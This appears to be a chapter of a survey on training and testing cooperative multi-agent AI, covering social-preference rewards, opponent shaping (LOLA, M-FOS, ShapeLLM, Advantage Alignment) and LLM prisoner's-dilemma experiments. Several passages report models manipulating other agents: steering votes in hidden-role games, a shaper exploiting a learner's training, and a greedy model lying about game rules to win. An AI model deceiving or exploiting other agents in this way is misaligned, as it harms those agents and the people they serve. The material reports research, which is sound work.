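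Another problem arises when agents share a team bonus but each bears its own costs. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which an agent can either keep a reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a fee *k* to uncover a hazard facing another agent. In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that uncovering the hazard earned the team a bonus of 1. An agent that receives a share *s* of the bonus gains by investigating only if

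*s* > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.1, the agent needs more than 45% of the bonus, so an equal split between two agents is enough. With a fee of 0.2, it needs more than 55%, so an equal split is not enough, even though the team would still gain 0.45.

Malenfant varied the fee and the share without retraining the models. GPT-5.6 Sol began to investigate in most cases at a share that was, on average, within 0.013 of the predicted one. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was 0.030. But Opus investigated in 46% of the decisions where it would lose by doing so, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 98%. Both models had compared the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes put the other agent's safety first. The formula therefore predicts behaviour well only for models that pursue the reward they are given.

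### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

An agent can also care about how its payoff compares with everyone else's. For *N* players, the inequality formula that Hughes and colleagues use becomes

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward and the sums run over all the other players. They compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt.

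In a simulated world, rewards arrive at different times. An agent that eats an apple would look rich for one step and then equal again, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade over time:

*e*ⱼ(*t*) = γλ*e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*),

where λ helps to set how quickly old rewards fade. The agent's own latest reward still counts directly, while *e* replaces *r* in the two penalty terms. Because the totals last for several steps, an agent keeps incurring a penalty for the same apple. This helps to explain how a small β can have a large effect. Their best results came with β at 0.05 and α at 5.

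In Cleanup, two agents in each group of five guilty agents regularly cleaned the river, and the group earned far more than ordinary learners did. Cleaning relieves guilt quickly because it makes apples grow for the others. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, since leaving an apple on the tree has a less predictable effect on what others get.

Envy, by contrast, did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable. Agents could fine each other, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. The envious agent fined those earning more than it did, which were often the ones eating too many apples. The fines also cancelled out much of the reward that the group gained by conserving apples.

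These simple versions of guilt and envy both work by giving agents feedback sooner. Without them, an agent that overeats in Harvest would have to connect taking an apple with a shortage much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared.

### Aiming for a particular split

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a preferred division of rewards instead. They express the actual division as an angle,

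θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the difference between θ and its target. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° is an equal split, and 90° is altruistic.

The angle measures how the players divide the rewards, not their total. In the restaurant game, payoffs of 3 each and 1 each both give 45°. If the penalty for missing the target by 45° is more than 1 point, agents aiming for an equal split no longer gain by exploiting a cooperator, but they still prefer defecting to cooperating with a defector. They are in a stag hunt and can remain stuck in mutual defection. For agents with a target of 90°, the same penalty makes cooperation dominant.

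The experiments fit this analysis. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The agents played in random groups of five. In the table, an equality score of 1 means that every agent earned the same reward.

| Population's targets | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
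|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents aiming for an equal split did little better than selfish ones. Altruists earned much more in total, but most of the reward went to a minority who specialised in eating the apples. The altruists all wanted others to have the apples, which could only happen if some of them ate.

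McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations learn better general policies, and report higher median returns for mixed populations in both worlds. However, they trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, while the most successful mixed ones averaged 75°. At 45°, the only average both kinds shared, mixing made little difference. The advantage may come mostly from agents that mostly favor others but still seek some reward for themselves. Comparing the mixed populations with a uniform one at 75° would have been a better test.

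### Rewarding influence and giving gifts

Guilt, envy and target splits all require an agent to see what others earn. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding agents for affecting what others do. At each step, an agent compares the partner's likely actions, given what the agent actually did, with the average over everything it could have done instead. The bonus is the difference between these two sets of probabilities:

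influence = Σ P(*b* | *a*) × log[P(*b* | *a*)/P(*b*)],

where *a* is the agent's action and the sum runs over the partner's possible actions *b*. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of this bonus and its ordinary reward.

In Cleanup and Harvest, groups with the influence bonus earned more than ordinary learners and more than agents that could see each other's actions but had no bonus. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its partners could infer from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a later version, agents learned to predict each other's actions and calculated the bonus from those predictions, so they could train without access to each other's policies.

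The bonus does not depend on whether the influence is good or bad. Suppose Ada's assistant cooperates half the time, and Ben's cooperates with probability 0.9 after Ada's cooperates and 0.1 after it defects. The influence is then about 0.37 for both actions, so the bonus gives Ada's assistant no reason to cooperate. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative. They argue that this is not a problem when agents get the bonus only for messages, because a listener trained on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. That seems right once the listener has learned which messages to ignore, but a misleading message could still influence it before then.

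Language models can also learn to influence others. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes agents trained on games such as Avalon, in which players have hidden roles. The agents learned to steer other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect. Because players in these games hide their roles, this skill does not necessarily benefit the players whose votes change.

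Agents could also learn to give each other part of their reward. If both assistants always give away a fraction *f* of their payoffs, each keeps 1 − *f* of its own and receives *f* of its partner's. This has the same effect as putting a weight of *f*/(1 − *f*) on the partner's payoff, so cooperation becomes dominant once *f* is above 1/4.

Agents that can choose whether to give face the original problem again, because a gift immediately reduces the giver's reward and is worthwhile only if it changes the partner's behaviour. Suppose Ada's assistant offers 2 points to Ben's assistant for cooperating. Cooperating costs Ben's assistant 1 point and gives Ada's 3, so each would gain 1 point overall. But once Ben's assistant has cooperated, Ada's does better by keeping the 2 points, unless the transfer is enforceable or the two will meet again. An independent learner may also never discover the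 benefit of giving, because it doesn't consider how its gifts change what its partner learns.

### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied this approach to Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, with the same payoffs as the restaurant game. The prompt gave the payoff table and both players' previous moves, but called the choices "action1" and "action2" so that the model would not simply recall what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. The model trained for 1,000 episodes against tit-for-tat or another learning model, with one of four rewards:

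- its own payoff
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and otherwise nothing
- the sum of both players' payoffs, equivalent to a *w* of 1
- its own payoff together with the penalty

When rewarded for its own payoff, the model learned to defect against tit-for-tat, which is a poor strategy in a long game. This is probably because the reward for each answer covered only the current round, so later retaliation did not lower it. With the penalty alone, the model almost never defected against a cooperator, and with the summed payoffs it learned mutual cooperation. The model trained on both its own payoff and the penalty cooperated about half the time, but also avoided defecting against cooperators. Models first trained on their own payoff for 500 episodes could largely unlearn defection in another 500 with either purely moral reward (the penalty alone or the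 summed payoffs).

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, including the stag hunt and chicken, with the actions renamed. Models trained on the penalty still avoided defecting against cooperators. The model trained on summed payoffs cooperated almost regardless of the game or its partner's last move, even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total. It had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise joint welfare, a mistake that would not show up in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating also produces the highest total.

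*MoralReason* (2025) raises a related objection, that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that a moral principle had carried over. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) found that the benefits of such training partly survived adversarial prompts in larger models, though the largest model lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy on an ethics test.

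Developers can also train agents without trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that calculates the best move under a chosen set of preferences and trains GPT-4o to imitate it. The developer has to work out the right answers in advance, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the agent's answers.

### Who would deploy these agents?

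An agent that values its partner's payoff is easy to exploit. If Ada's assistant gives Ben's payoff a weight above 1/3 and Ben's assistant gives Ada's payoff no weight, Ada's always cooperates and Ben's always defects, so Ada gets 0 and Ben gets 4. The owners face the same dilemma when they choose which assistant to use, because Ada gains a point by choosing a selfish one whatever Ben chooses. Competing developers have the same incentive, so they may not adopt a training method even if it produces cooperation in the laboratory.

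The experiments support this objection. Hughes and colleagues described their guilty agents as quite exploitable and found that guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. The model that Tennant and colleagues trained on summed payoffs cooperated even with partners that had just defected.

Conditional values offer some protection against partners that defect. Models trained on the penalty mostly defected after their partner had defected, which the penalty allows. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, an agent that always cooperates scores 10 points less than one that always defects, while an agent that cooperates once and then retaliates scores only 1 point less. But the retaliating agent has to recognise defection correctly, which is much harder in a simulated world than in a payoff table.

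Another reply is that one developer often controls many of the agents that meet. Suppose a share *m* of its agents' encounters are with each other, and the agents can't tell whose agent they are facing. If the developer switches all of them from defection to cooperation, each loses 1 point per encounter by cooperating and gains 3 points whenever its partner has switched too. The average change per encounter is 3*m* − 1, so the developer benefits if more than a third of its agents' encounters are with each other. The threshold is the same as for *w*, because *m* is the share of the benefit that goes to the developer's own agents. This holds whatever the other agents do, as long as they don't change their behaviour in response.

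This argument is convincing when the developer cares about the total, as a delivery company does with its own robots. Many current systems are like this. The argument is weaker for personal assistants, even if the same company makes both Ada's and Ben's. The company may prefer that the assistants cooperate, but Ada still gets a better dinner by telling hers to be selfish or by switching to a competitor's assistant. The company would have to prevent such instructions without losing the customers who want to give them.

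The argument also changes if agents can recognise each other. A developer could then train its agents to cooperate among themselves and defect against other developers' agents, which would protect them from exploitation. But if two developers did this, their agents would defect against each other and earn only 1 point each whenever they met.

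## Training agents to influence how their partners learn

Unlike shared rewards, guilt and gifts, which change an agent's goals, opponent shaping keeps the agent's own reward the same. The agent learns to act in ways that steer its partner's learning in a direction it prefers. Independent learners come to defect because each ignores the reward it loses as its partner's behavior changes. An agent that could foresee and affect that loss would have a selfish reason to prevent mutual defection.

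### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. An independent learner takes a small step in whatever direction raises its own payoff:

change in θ₁ = ε∇₁V₁,

where ε is the step size and ∇₁ is the rate of change as θ₁ varies. A LOLA agent tries to raise the payoff it will get after its partner's next step, which it assumes to be η∇₂V₂. This adds a second term:

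change in θ₁ = ε∇₁V₁ + εη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₂V₁ measures what the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own policy changes the direction of the partner's learning step. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, the agent treats that step as a function of its own policy, rather than just predicting the step and responding to it.

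In a single restaurant game the added term is zero. Ben's assistant gains by cooperating less whatever Ada's does, so Ada's has no way to change the direction of its step. Shaping requires a policy that responds to the partner. Suppose that in a long game Ada's assistant cooperates with probability *c* after Ben's has cooperated and *d* after Ben's has defected, while Ben's cooperates in a share *q* of all rounds. When *q* rises, Ben's average payoff changes at a rate of

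3(*c* − *d*) − 1.

If *c*, *d* and *q* all start at ½ and η is 0.1, the two terms change Ada's policy as follows, with the common factor ε left out.

| | Ordinary gradient | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***c*, cooperating after cooperation** | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| ***d*, cooperating after defection** | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

An independent learner would lower both probabilities at the same rate here, so it would not become more responsive to Ben's assistant. LOLA raises *c* and lowers *d*, which moves the policy towards tit-for-tat. Once *c* exceeds *d* by more than 1/3, Ben's assistant gains by cooperating more, even though it still pursues only its own payoff.

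Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Adding 3 to each of their payoffs changes no incentives and gives the 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Tewolde and colleagues use. On that scale, full cooperation gives each agent 2 per round. Over 50 runs, two independent learners ended up averaging 1.02 per round, and two LOLA agents 1.94. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for the independent learners. The researchers also paired the two methods with each other. The table shows the score of the agent in the row.

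| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA agent** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An agent's owner does better with LOLA whichever method the partner uses, so the selfish choice of method leads to cooperation. This is not the case with agents that value their partner's payoff. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA. It scored 1.83 against a LOLA agent, compared with 1.96 for another LOLA agent, so they saw no sign of an arms race. They left open whether an adversary with a broader search method could exploit LOLA.

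In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, while independent learners took coins indiscriminately. But each LOLA agent had access to the parameters of its partner's policy. When it had to estimate these parameters from the partner's moves, the share fell to about 60%.

### What later methods changed

A LOLA agent has to know how its partner learns, and it looks only one update ahead. It also relies on second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from play. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly expects the other to take an ordinary learning step. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

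Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes it as an inner agent that plays each episode and an outer agent that adjusts the inner agent's policy while the partner keeps updating between episodes. The outer agent maximises the total reward over all episodes, so it can learn to accept a loss now to make the partner more cooperative later. It learns by trial and error how its actions affect the partner's learning, so it doesn't need a formula for that learning. However, the two-agent structure is hard to scale up.

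*LOQA* (2024) trains an agent to influence its partner's Q-values, the partner's estimates of how much each action is worth. According to Piche and colleagues, the agent controls those estimates by changing how likely different courses of play are.

Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted for language models, also assumes that the partner favours actions with high Q-values. It then needs only a small change to the ordinary update. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary learning reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

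A₁(*t*) + βγA₂(*t*) × Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) A₁(*k*),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*, and β sets the strength of the effect. Everything that multiplies A₂(*t*) acts as a weight on the partner's payoff, like the *w* of the previous section, except that it now rises and falls with how well the agent has recently done. If we count only the current round, the update reinforces cooperation in the restaurant game when this weight is above 1/3, the same threshold as for *w*. After a run of bad rounds the weight is negative, and the update reinforces moves that hurt the partner. The result is a form of reciprocity. During training the method needs to know the partner's advantages, but the finished agent does not.

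### Why two extortioners can end up cooperating

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a single network on the long game of M-FOS. The network reads the history of many episodes in order. A partner usually updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel, so a move in one game influences how the partner later plays in all of them. Their training rule therefore credits each move with the later payoffs from the whole batch. The M-FOS rule gives the current episode too much weight, and when they trained the same network with it, the whole group ended up defecting.

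They also explained why shaping leads to cooperation, which earlier work had left unclear. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma simple enough for payoffs to be calculated exactly, a learning-aware agent facing an independent learner learned to extort it, which means making cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. This happened even when the learning-aware agent started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, both became cooperative.

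The extortion strategy from the restaurant game shows why. Suppose both assistants cooperate with probability 0.6 after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. Each ends up with a score of 1. If Ada's assistant starts cooperating one time in ten after a defection, Ben's reciprocates often enough to raise Ada's score to 1.11, while Ben's rises to 1.34. Ben's assistant has the same incentive. Given the other's strategy, each agent gains by becoming more generous, and this continues as long as both remain responsive enough.

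In a third experiment, learning-aware agents reached cooperation in groups that also contained independent learners, but a group of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. An agent first becomes responsive because this lets it extort the independent learners, and other learning-aware agents then push it from extortion towards cooperation. Without the independent learners, an agent never sees a partner's policy change in response to its own.

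This account can also explain how LOLA agents behave. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking ordinary learning steps from its current policy, although the partner is actually another LOLA agent. After only a few steps, the simulated partner is still close to an extortioner, but it is also a learner the agent can influence. After 20 steps, the simulated partner has moved far from the real one, and Meulemans and colleagues found that the agents then tried to extort each other and earned little.

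When agents had to learn from play, those trained with the full method again extorted independent learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they faced. Meulemans and colleagues also tested the method in a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents could temporarily freeze each other with a beam. Agents trained in a mixed group froze each other less often than those trained with earlier methods, and shared the cleaning more evenly. Against independent learners alone, the agents got their partners to do more of the cleaning. Those partners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods, because there was less fighting and more fruit. The researchers ran each of these experiments with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run.

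### Cooperation from ordinary training

All these methods contain a special device, such as a simulated learning step or a strict division between fast and slow learners. In February 2026 Weis and colleagues argued that such devices are unnecessary if an agent meets a sufficiently varied set of partners. Their agents were small sequence models that played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma used by Foerster and colleagues, with a constant added to the payoffs. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

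They trained some agents with a standard method for independent learners. Others used a new method in which a network learns to predict moves and rewards, and the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead to compare its options. Both kinds converged to cooperation in tests with 10 random seeds. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, the agents fell into mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start which kind of partner it was facing, by giving it a fixed partner's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner.

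To explain this, they trained agents in stages.

1. **Varied partners teach adaptation.** An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. Its network's weights stay the same while this happens. The adaptation takes place through what the network has seen so far, which is known as in-context learning.
2. **Adaptation invites extortion.** The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because a partner that looks for its best reply can be led into unequal cooperation. On the scale where full cooperation gives each player 2, the new agent earned about 1.9 with the predictive method and about 2.25 with the standard one.
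3. **Mutual extortion turns into cooperation.** Two of these extortioners then trained against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more during a game, and the weight updates made the change permanent.

In the mixed group, all three processes run at once, and each agent has both roles. It adapts quickly within a game, which lets others shape it, and its weights change slowly in response to how others adapt. This explains why identifying the partner is so harmful. An agent that already knows it faces a learner doesn't need to watch how that partner behaves. It can defect whenever it gets the signal, and a partner that never adapts cannot be shaped. The result should not count against identity systems for deployed agents in general, because the signal in this experiment carried no record of the partner's past behavior.

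The evidence is stronger for the overall result, and for the two conditions that eliminated it, than for the chain of causes. With the standard training method, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The study also used only one game and one proportion of fixed partners.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result will carry over to large language models, which already learn in context and have trained on varied behaviour. If so, ordinary reinforcement learning might be enough to make such models cooperate. Piche and colleagues have evidence that it isn't, at least when a model trains only against itself. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximise their own rewards in three games, and all came to play greedily. In one experiment, models also played against saved earlier versions of themselves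 and still became greedy. This does not contradict Weis and colleagues' result, because earlier versions of a model are a narrow set of partners. A direct test would train language models against many unrelated fixed strategies.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues studied whether one language model can steer another's training. Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on M-FOS but uses a single model and puts the memory in that model's prompt. They used Gemma-2-2b-it, the small model that Tennant and colleagues trained on moral rewards, and the same payoffs as in the restaurant game.

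Training ran in trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds, and the two models played five such series in parallel. The partner, an independent learner, saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in the trial. It updated its weights only at the end of the trial, so it could observe the effects of several of its partner's updates before making its own.

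Without a shaper, both models learned to defect and got 1.00 each. With one, the shaper got 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, averaged over five seeds. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while so that its partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it again until it almost always defected.

This goes beyond extortion in the usual sense. An extortioner whose partner has learned its best reply can get at most 3.67 in this game, because the partner can secure 1 by always defecting. Here the partner's training settled on a policy that earned it well below 1, and the shaper was exploiting the learning process itself. When an independent learner was given a similar count of outcomes within each episode, both models scored 1.00, so the extra information alone did not produce the effect. The shaper also succeeded against partners that began by cooperating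 about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

The same method can help both players when the shaper's reward favours it. In a stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for hunting the stag together and 1 for both hunting hares, nine in ten pairs of independent learners settled on hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. The pair then cooperated almost all the time, and the partner averaged 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs worked badly, because the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected.

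Piche and colleagues instead aimed to train a model that cooperates without letting others exploit it. Besides the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they used two games about dividing items. In the richer one, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

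If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five a round. Those five are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, so both average 27.5 a round. If the player who values the coins more always gets all ten, both average 50. The players can reach an average of 50 only if they tell the truth about their hands and the one with the losing hand lets the other take all the coins.

The researchers trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on their own rewards, on summed rewards, or with Advantage Alignment, using eight seeds for each method. The models trained on their own rewards told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin.

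| Training | Average with its own kind | Score against a greedy model | Greedy model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation to protect its models from exploitation. They lost only a little to greedy models, while models trained on summed rewards lost heavily. They were not entirely fair, scoring 44.9 against the models trained on summed rewards, which scored 37.1. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate produced something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but not the same robust cooperation in the two division games.

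A harder test is to freeze a model and train a new one to beat it. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy learner learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort. The learner sometimes lied about the rules, for instance by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim. The same training against an Advantage Alignment model produced a cooperative partner, because cooperation was the best reply to a model that punished greed and then forgave it. A developer would want a deployed agent to have this effect, since it doesn't depend on the other agent having been trained the same way.

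The method was not reliable, though. Two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

### When the same skill serves exploitation

Shaping can help or harm a partner. In the LOLA experiments, an independent learner's score rose from 1.01 to 1.46 when its partner switched to LOLA. With a ShapeLLM partner, a learner's score fell from 1.00 to 0.10. The difference may come from the shaper's training partners. In the main ShapeLLM experiments, a shaper faced only learners that could not shape it in return, the condition under which Meulemans and colleagues found extortion. An Advantage Alignment model, by contrast, trained with partners that reciprocated. But the two language-model studies also used different games, models and algorithms, so comparing them cannot establish that the partners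 made the difference.

If it did, developers' incentives would depend on what everyone else deploys. A shaper can get its owner a payoff of 3.96 against independent learners, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation, so developers have good reason to build exploiters. Agents that punish greed remove that advantage, so each one deployed would also protect people other than its owner by reducing the incentive to exploit.

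Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that agents which keep training on their interactions could be vulnerable even to partners that can only interact with them. Their experiment made steering an agent easier than it would usually be, because the partner learned from a single opponent and the researchers tuned the shaper's training settings for each game. A commercial model that learns from millions of conversations would be harder to steer, since any one conversation has little effect on an update. An attacker would need to control a large share of the conversations or keep trying to influence the model for a long time.

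Freezing a model's weights removes this route, but a partner can still exploit what the model learns during a game or practise against the model beforehand. In the second stage of the February experiment, the adaptive agent had frozen weights, and a new agent still extorted it by influencing what it learned during each game. GPT-OSS-120B did not learn between games either, and it lost to a partner that had practised against it. Such a partner needs only enough access to the finished model to find out what it will accept.

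It is not yet clear how much of this applies to the agents that companies now deploy. The largest model trained in this research has 7 billion parameters, and every experiment had two players. Larger groups could be harder, because reciprocity depends on directing a response at the player who deserves it. In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing punishes the other contributors along with the free-rider, so the free-rider may learn nothing from it.

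## Running the games with language models

Most companies that deploy an AI agent take an already trained language model and describe the situation to it in words. Researchers can study such models the same way, by writing the restaurant game into a prompt and recording what the model chooses. This makes it easy to compare dozens of models, but small changes to the prompt can alter the result.

### Setting up the experiment

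Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used a format that other researchers have since adopted. In each round, the model receives a text with three parts:

- the rules, which give the payoffs in words
- the history, which lists both players' earlier moves and scores
- a question asking for the next move

For Ada's assistant, the rules might include "if you choose J and the other player chooses F, you get 0 points", where J means booking one table and F means booking everything. Neutral letters keep the model from reacting to words like "defect". A program sends a matching text to the other player, adds both answers to the history and starts the next round.

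The model's only information about earlier rounds is what the program puts in the prompt. The agent in such an experiment is therefore the model plus the surrounding code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Two researchers who use the same model with different harnesses are testing different agents.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) matched Llama2 with a partner that always defected. Within about ten rounds, Llama2 was defecting consistently too. It continued to defect if the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. If the prompt showed the whole history, Llama2 gradually returned to cooperating and did so fully after round 50, a reversal that a ten-round experiment would have missed. The length of the history did not have this effect on Llama3 or GPT-3.5.

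Fontana and colleagues used the ten-round history from then on because it produced the sensible response. This choice was reasonable, but it partly tuned the agent towards strategic play before they measured how strategic it was.

Researchers also have to decide whether to give the model a goal. Fontana and colleagues told their models to get as many points as possible in the long run, while other prompts give only the rules.

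The last decision is how many games to run. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Akata and colleagues set it to zero, so repeating a question would add little information, and they varied the wording instead. Fontana and colleagues set it to 0.7 and played 100 games per condition, each lasting 100 rounds. Because every move depends on the history before it, it is safer to count the 100 games as independent observations than the 10,000 rounds.

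### Early models

Fontana and colleagues mostly paired the models with partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, whatever the model did. Llama2 almost never cooperated with partners that cooperated less than 40% of the time, but it switched quickly to cooperating once that rate passed 60 or 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with partners that mostly defected. Both models were more forgiving than people usually are towards partners that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its partner always cooperated.

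These models lost points by forgiving. A random partner's moves don't depend on what the model does, so defecting would earn the model an extra point in every round of the restaurant game (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). By that measure, Llama3 followed its instructions best. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human players had partners who could respond to them.

Akata and colleagues published their results in 2025 but tested models from 2023 or earlier: GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what this partner would do, it defected from the start. Defecting was selfish but not a mistake, because it earned GPT-4 10 points instead of 8 whenever the partner cooperated.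 When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again.

GPT-4 did worse in Bach or Stravinsky, the game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. In this version, meeting gave 10 points to the player who got its favourite place and 7 to the other. The partner alternated between the two places, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two met only half the time and it averaged 5 points a round. It could have averaged 8.5 by matching the partner's alternation. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on.

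When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate, which fixed much of the problem. They then had 195 people play against GPT-4 with and without this step. The prediction step raised people's scores in Bach or Stravinsky. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

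Some models coordinated better even then. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of game with somewhat newer models. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), letting models exchange messages improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-4o did better at Bach or Stravinsky without them. The results also varied between English, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts.

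### Do newer models cooperate less?

In 2025, researchers' concern shifted from models playing badly to models playing selfishly. Tewolde and colleagues cite Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) as evidence that training models to reason makes them less cooperative and more prone to free-riding. In Tewolde and colleagues' own one-shot games, however, recent models both with and without reasoning defected throughout.

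*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The prompts labeled the options with randomly chosen letters and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They moved in opposite directions in two lines of cheaper models.

| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
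|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Mini models** | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| **Google's Flash models** | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

These trends are sounder than some of the study's other comparisons because all six models in the table faced the same partners, including each other and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine most capable models met only scripted partners and played each combination of game and partner just once. A model that reciprocates will look more cooperative among friendlier partners, so the difference in partners could explain part of the gap between cheap and expensive models.

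This problem has less effect on cooperation rates that are measured separately for each of the partner's possible last moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more likely to cooperate after a defection than after cooperation, so a partner could exploit it by defecting.

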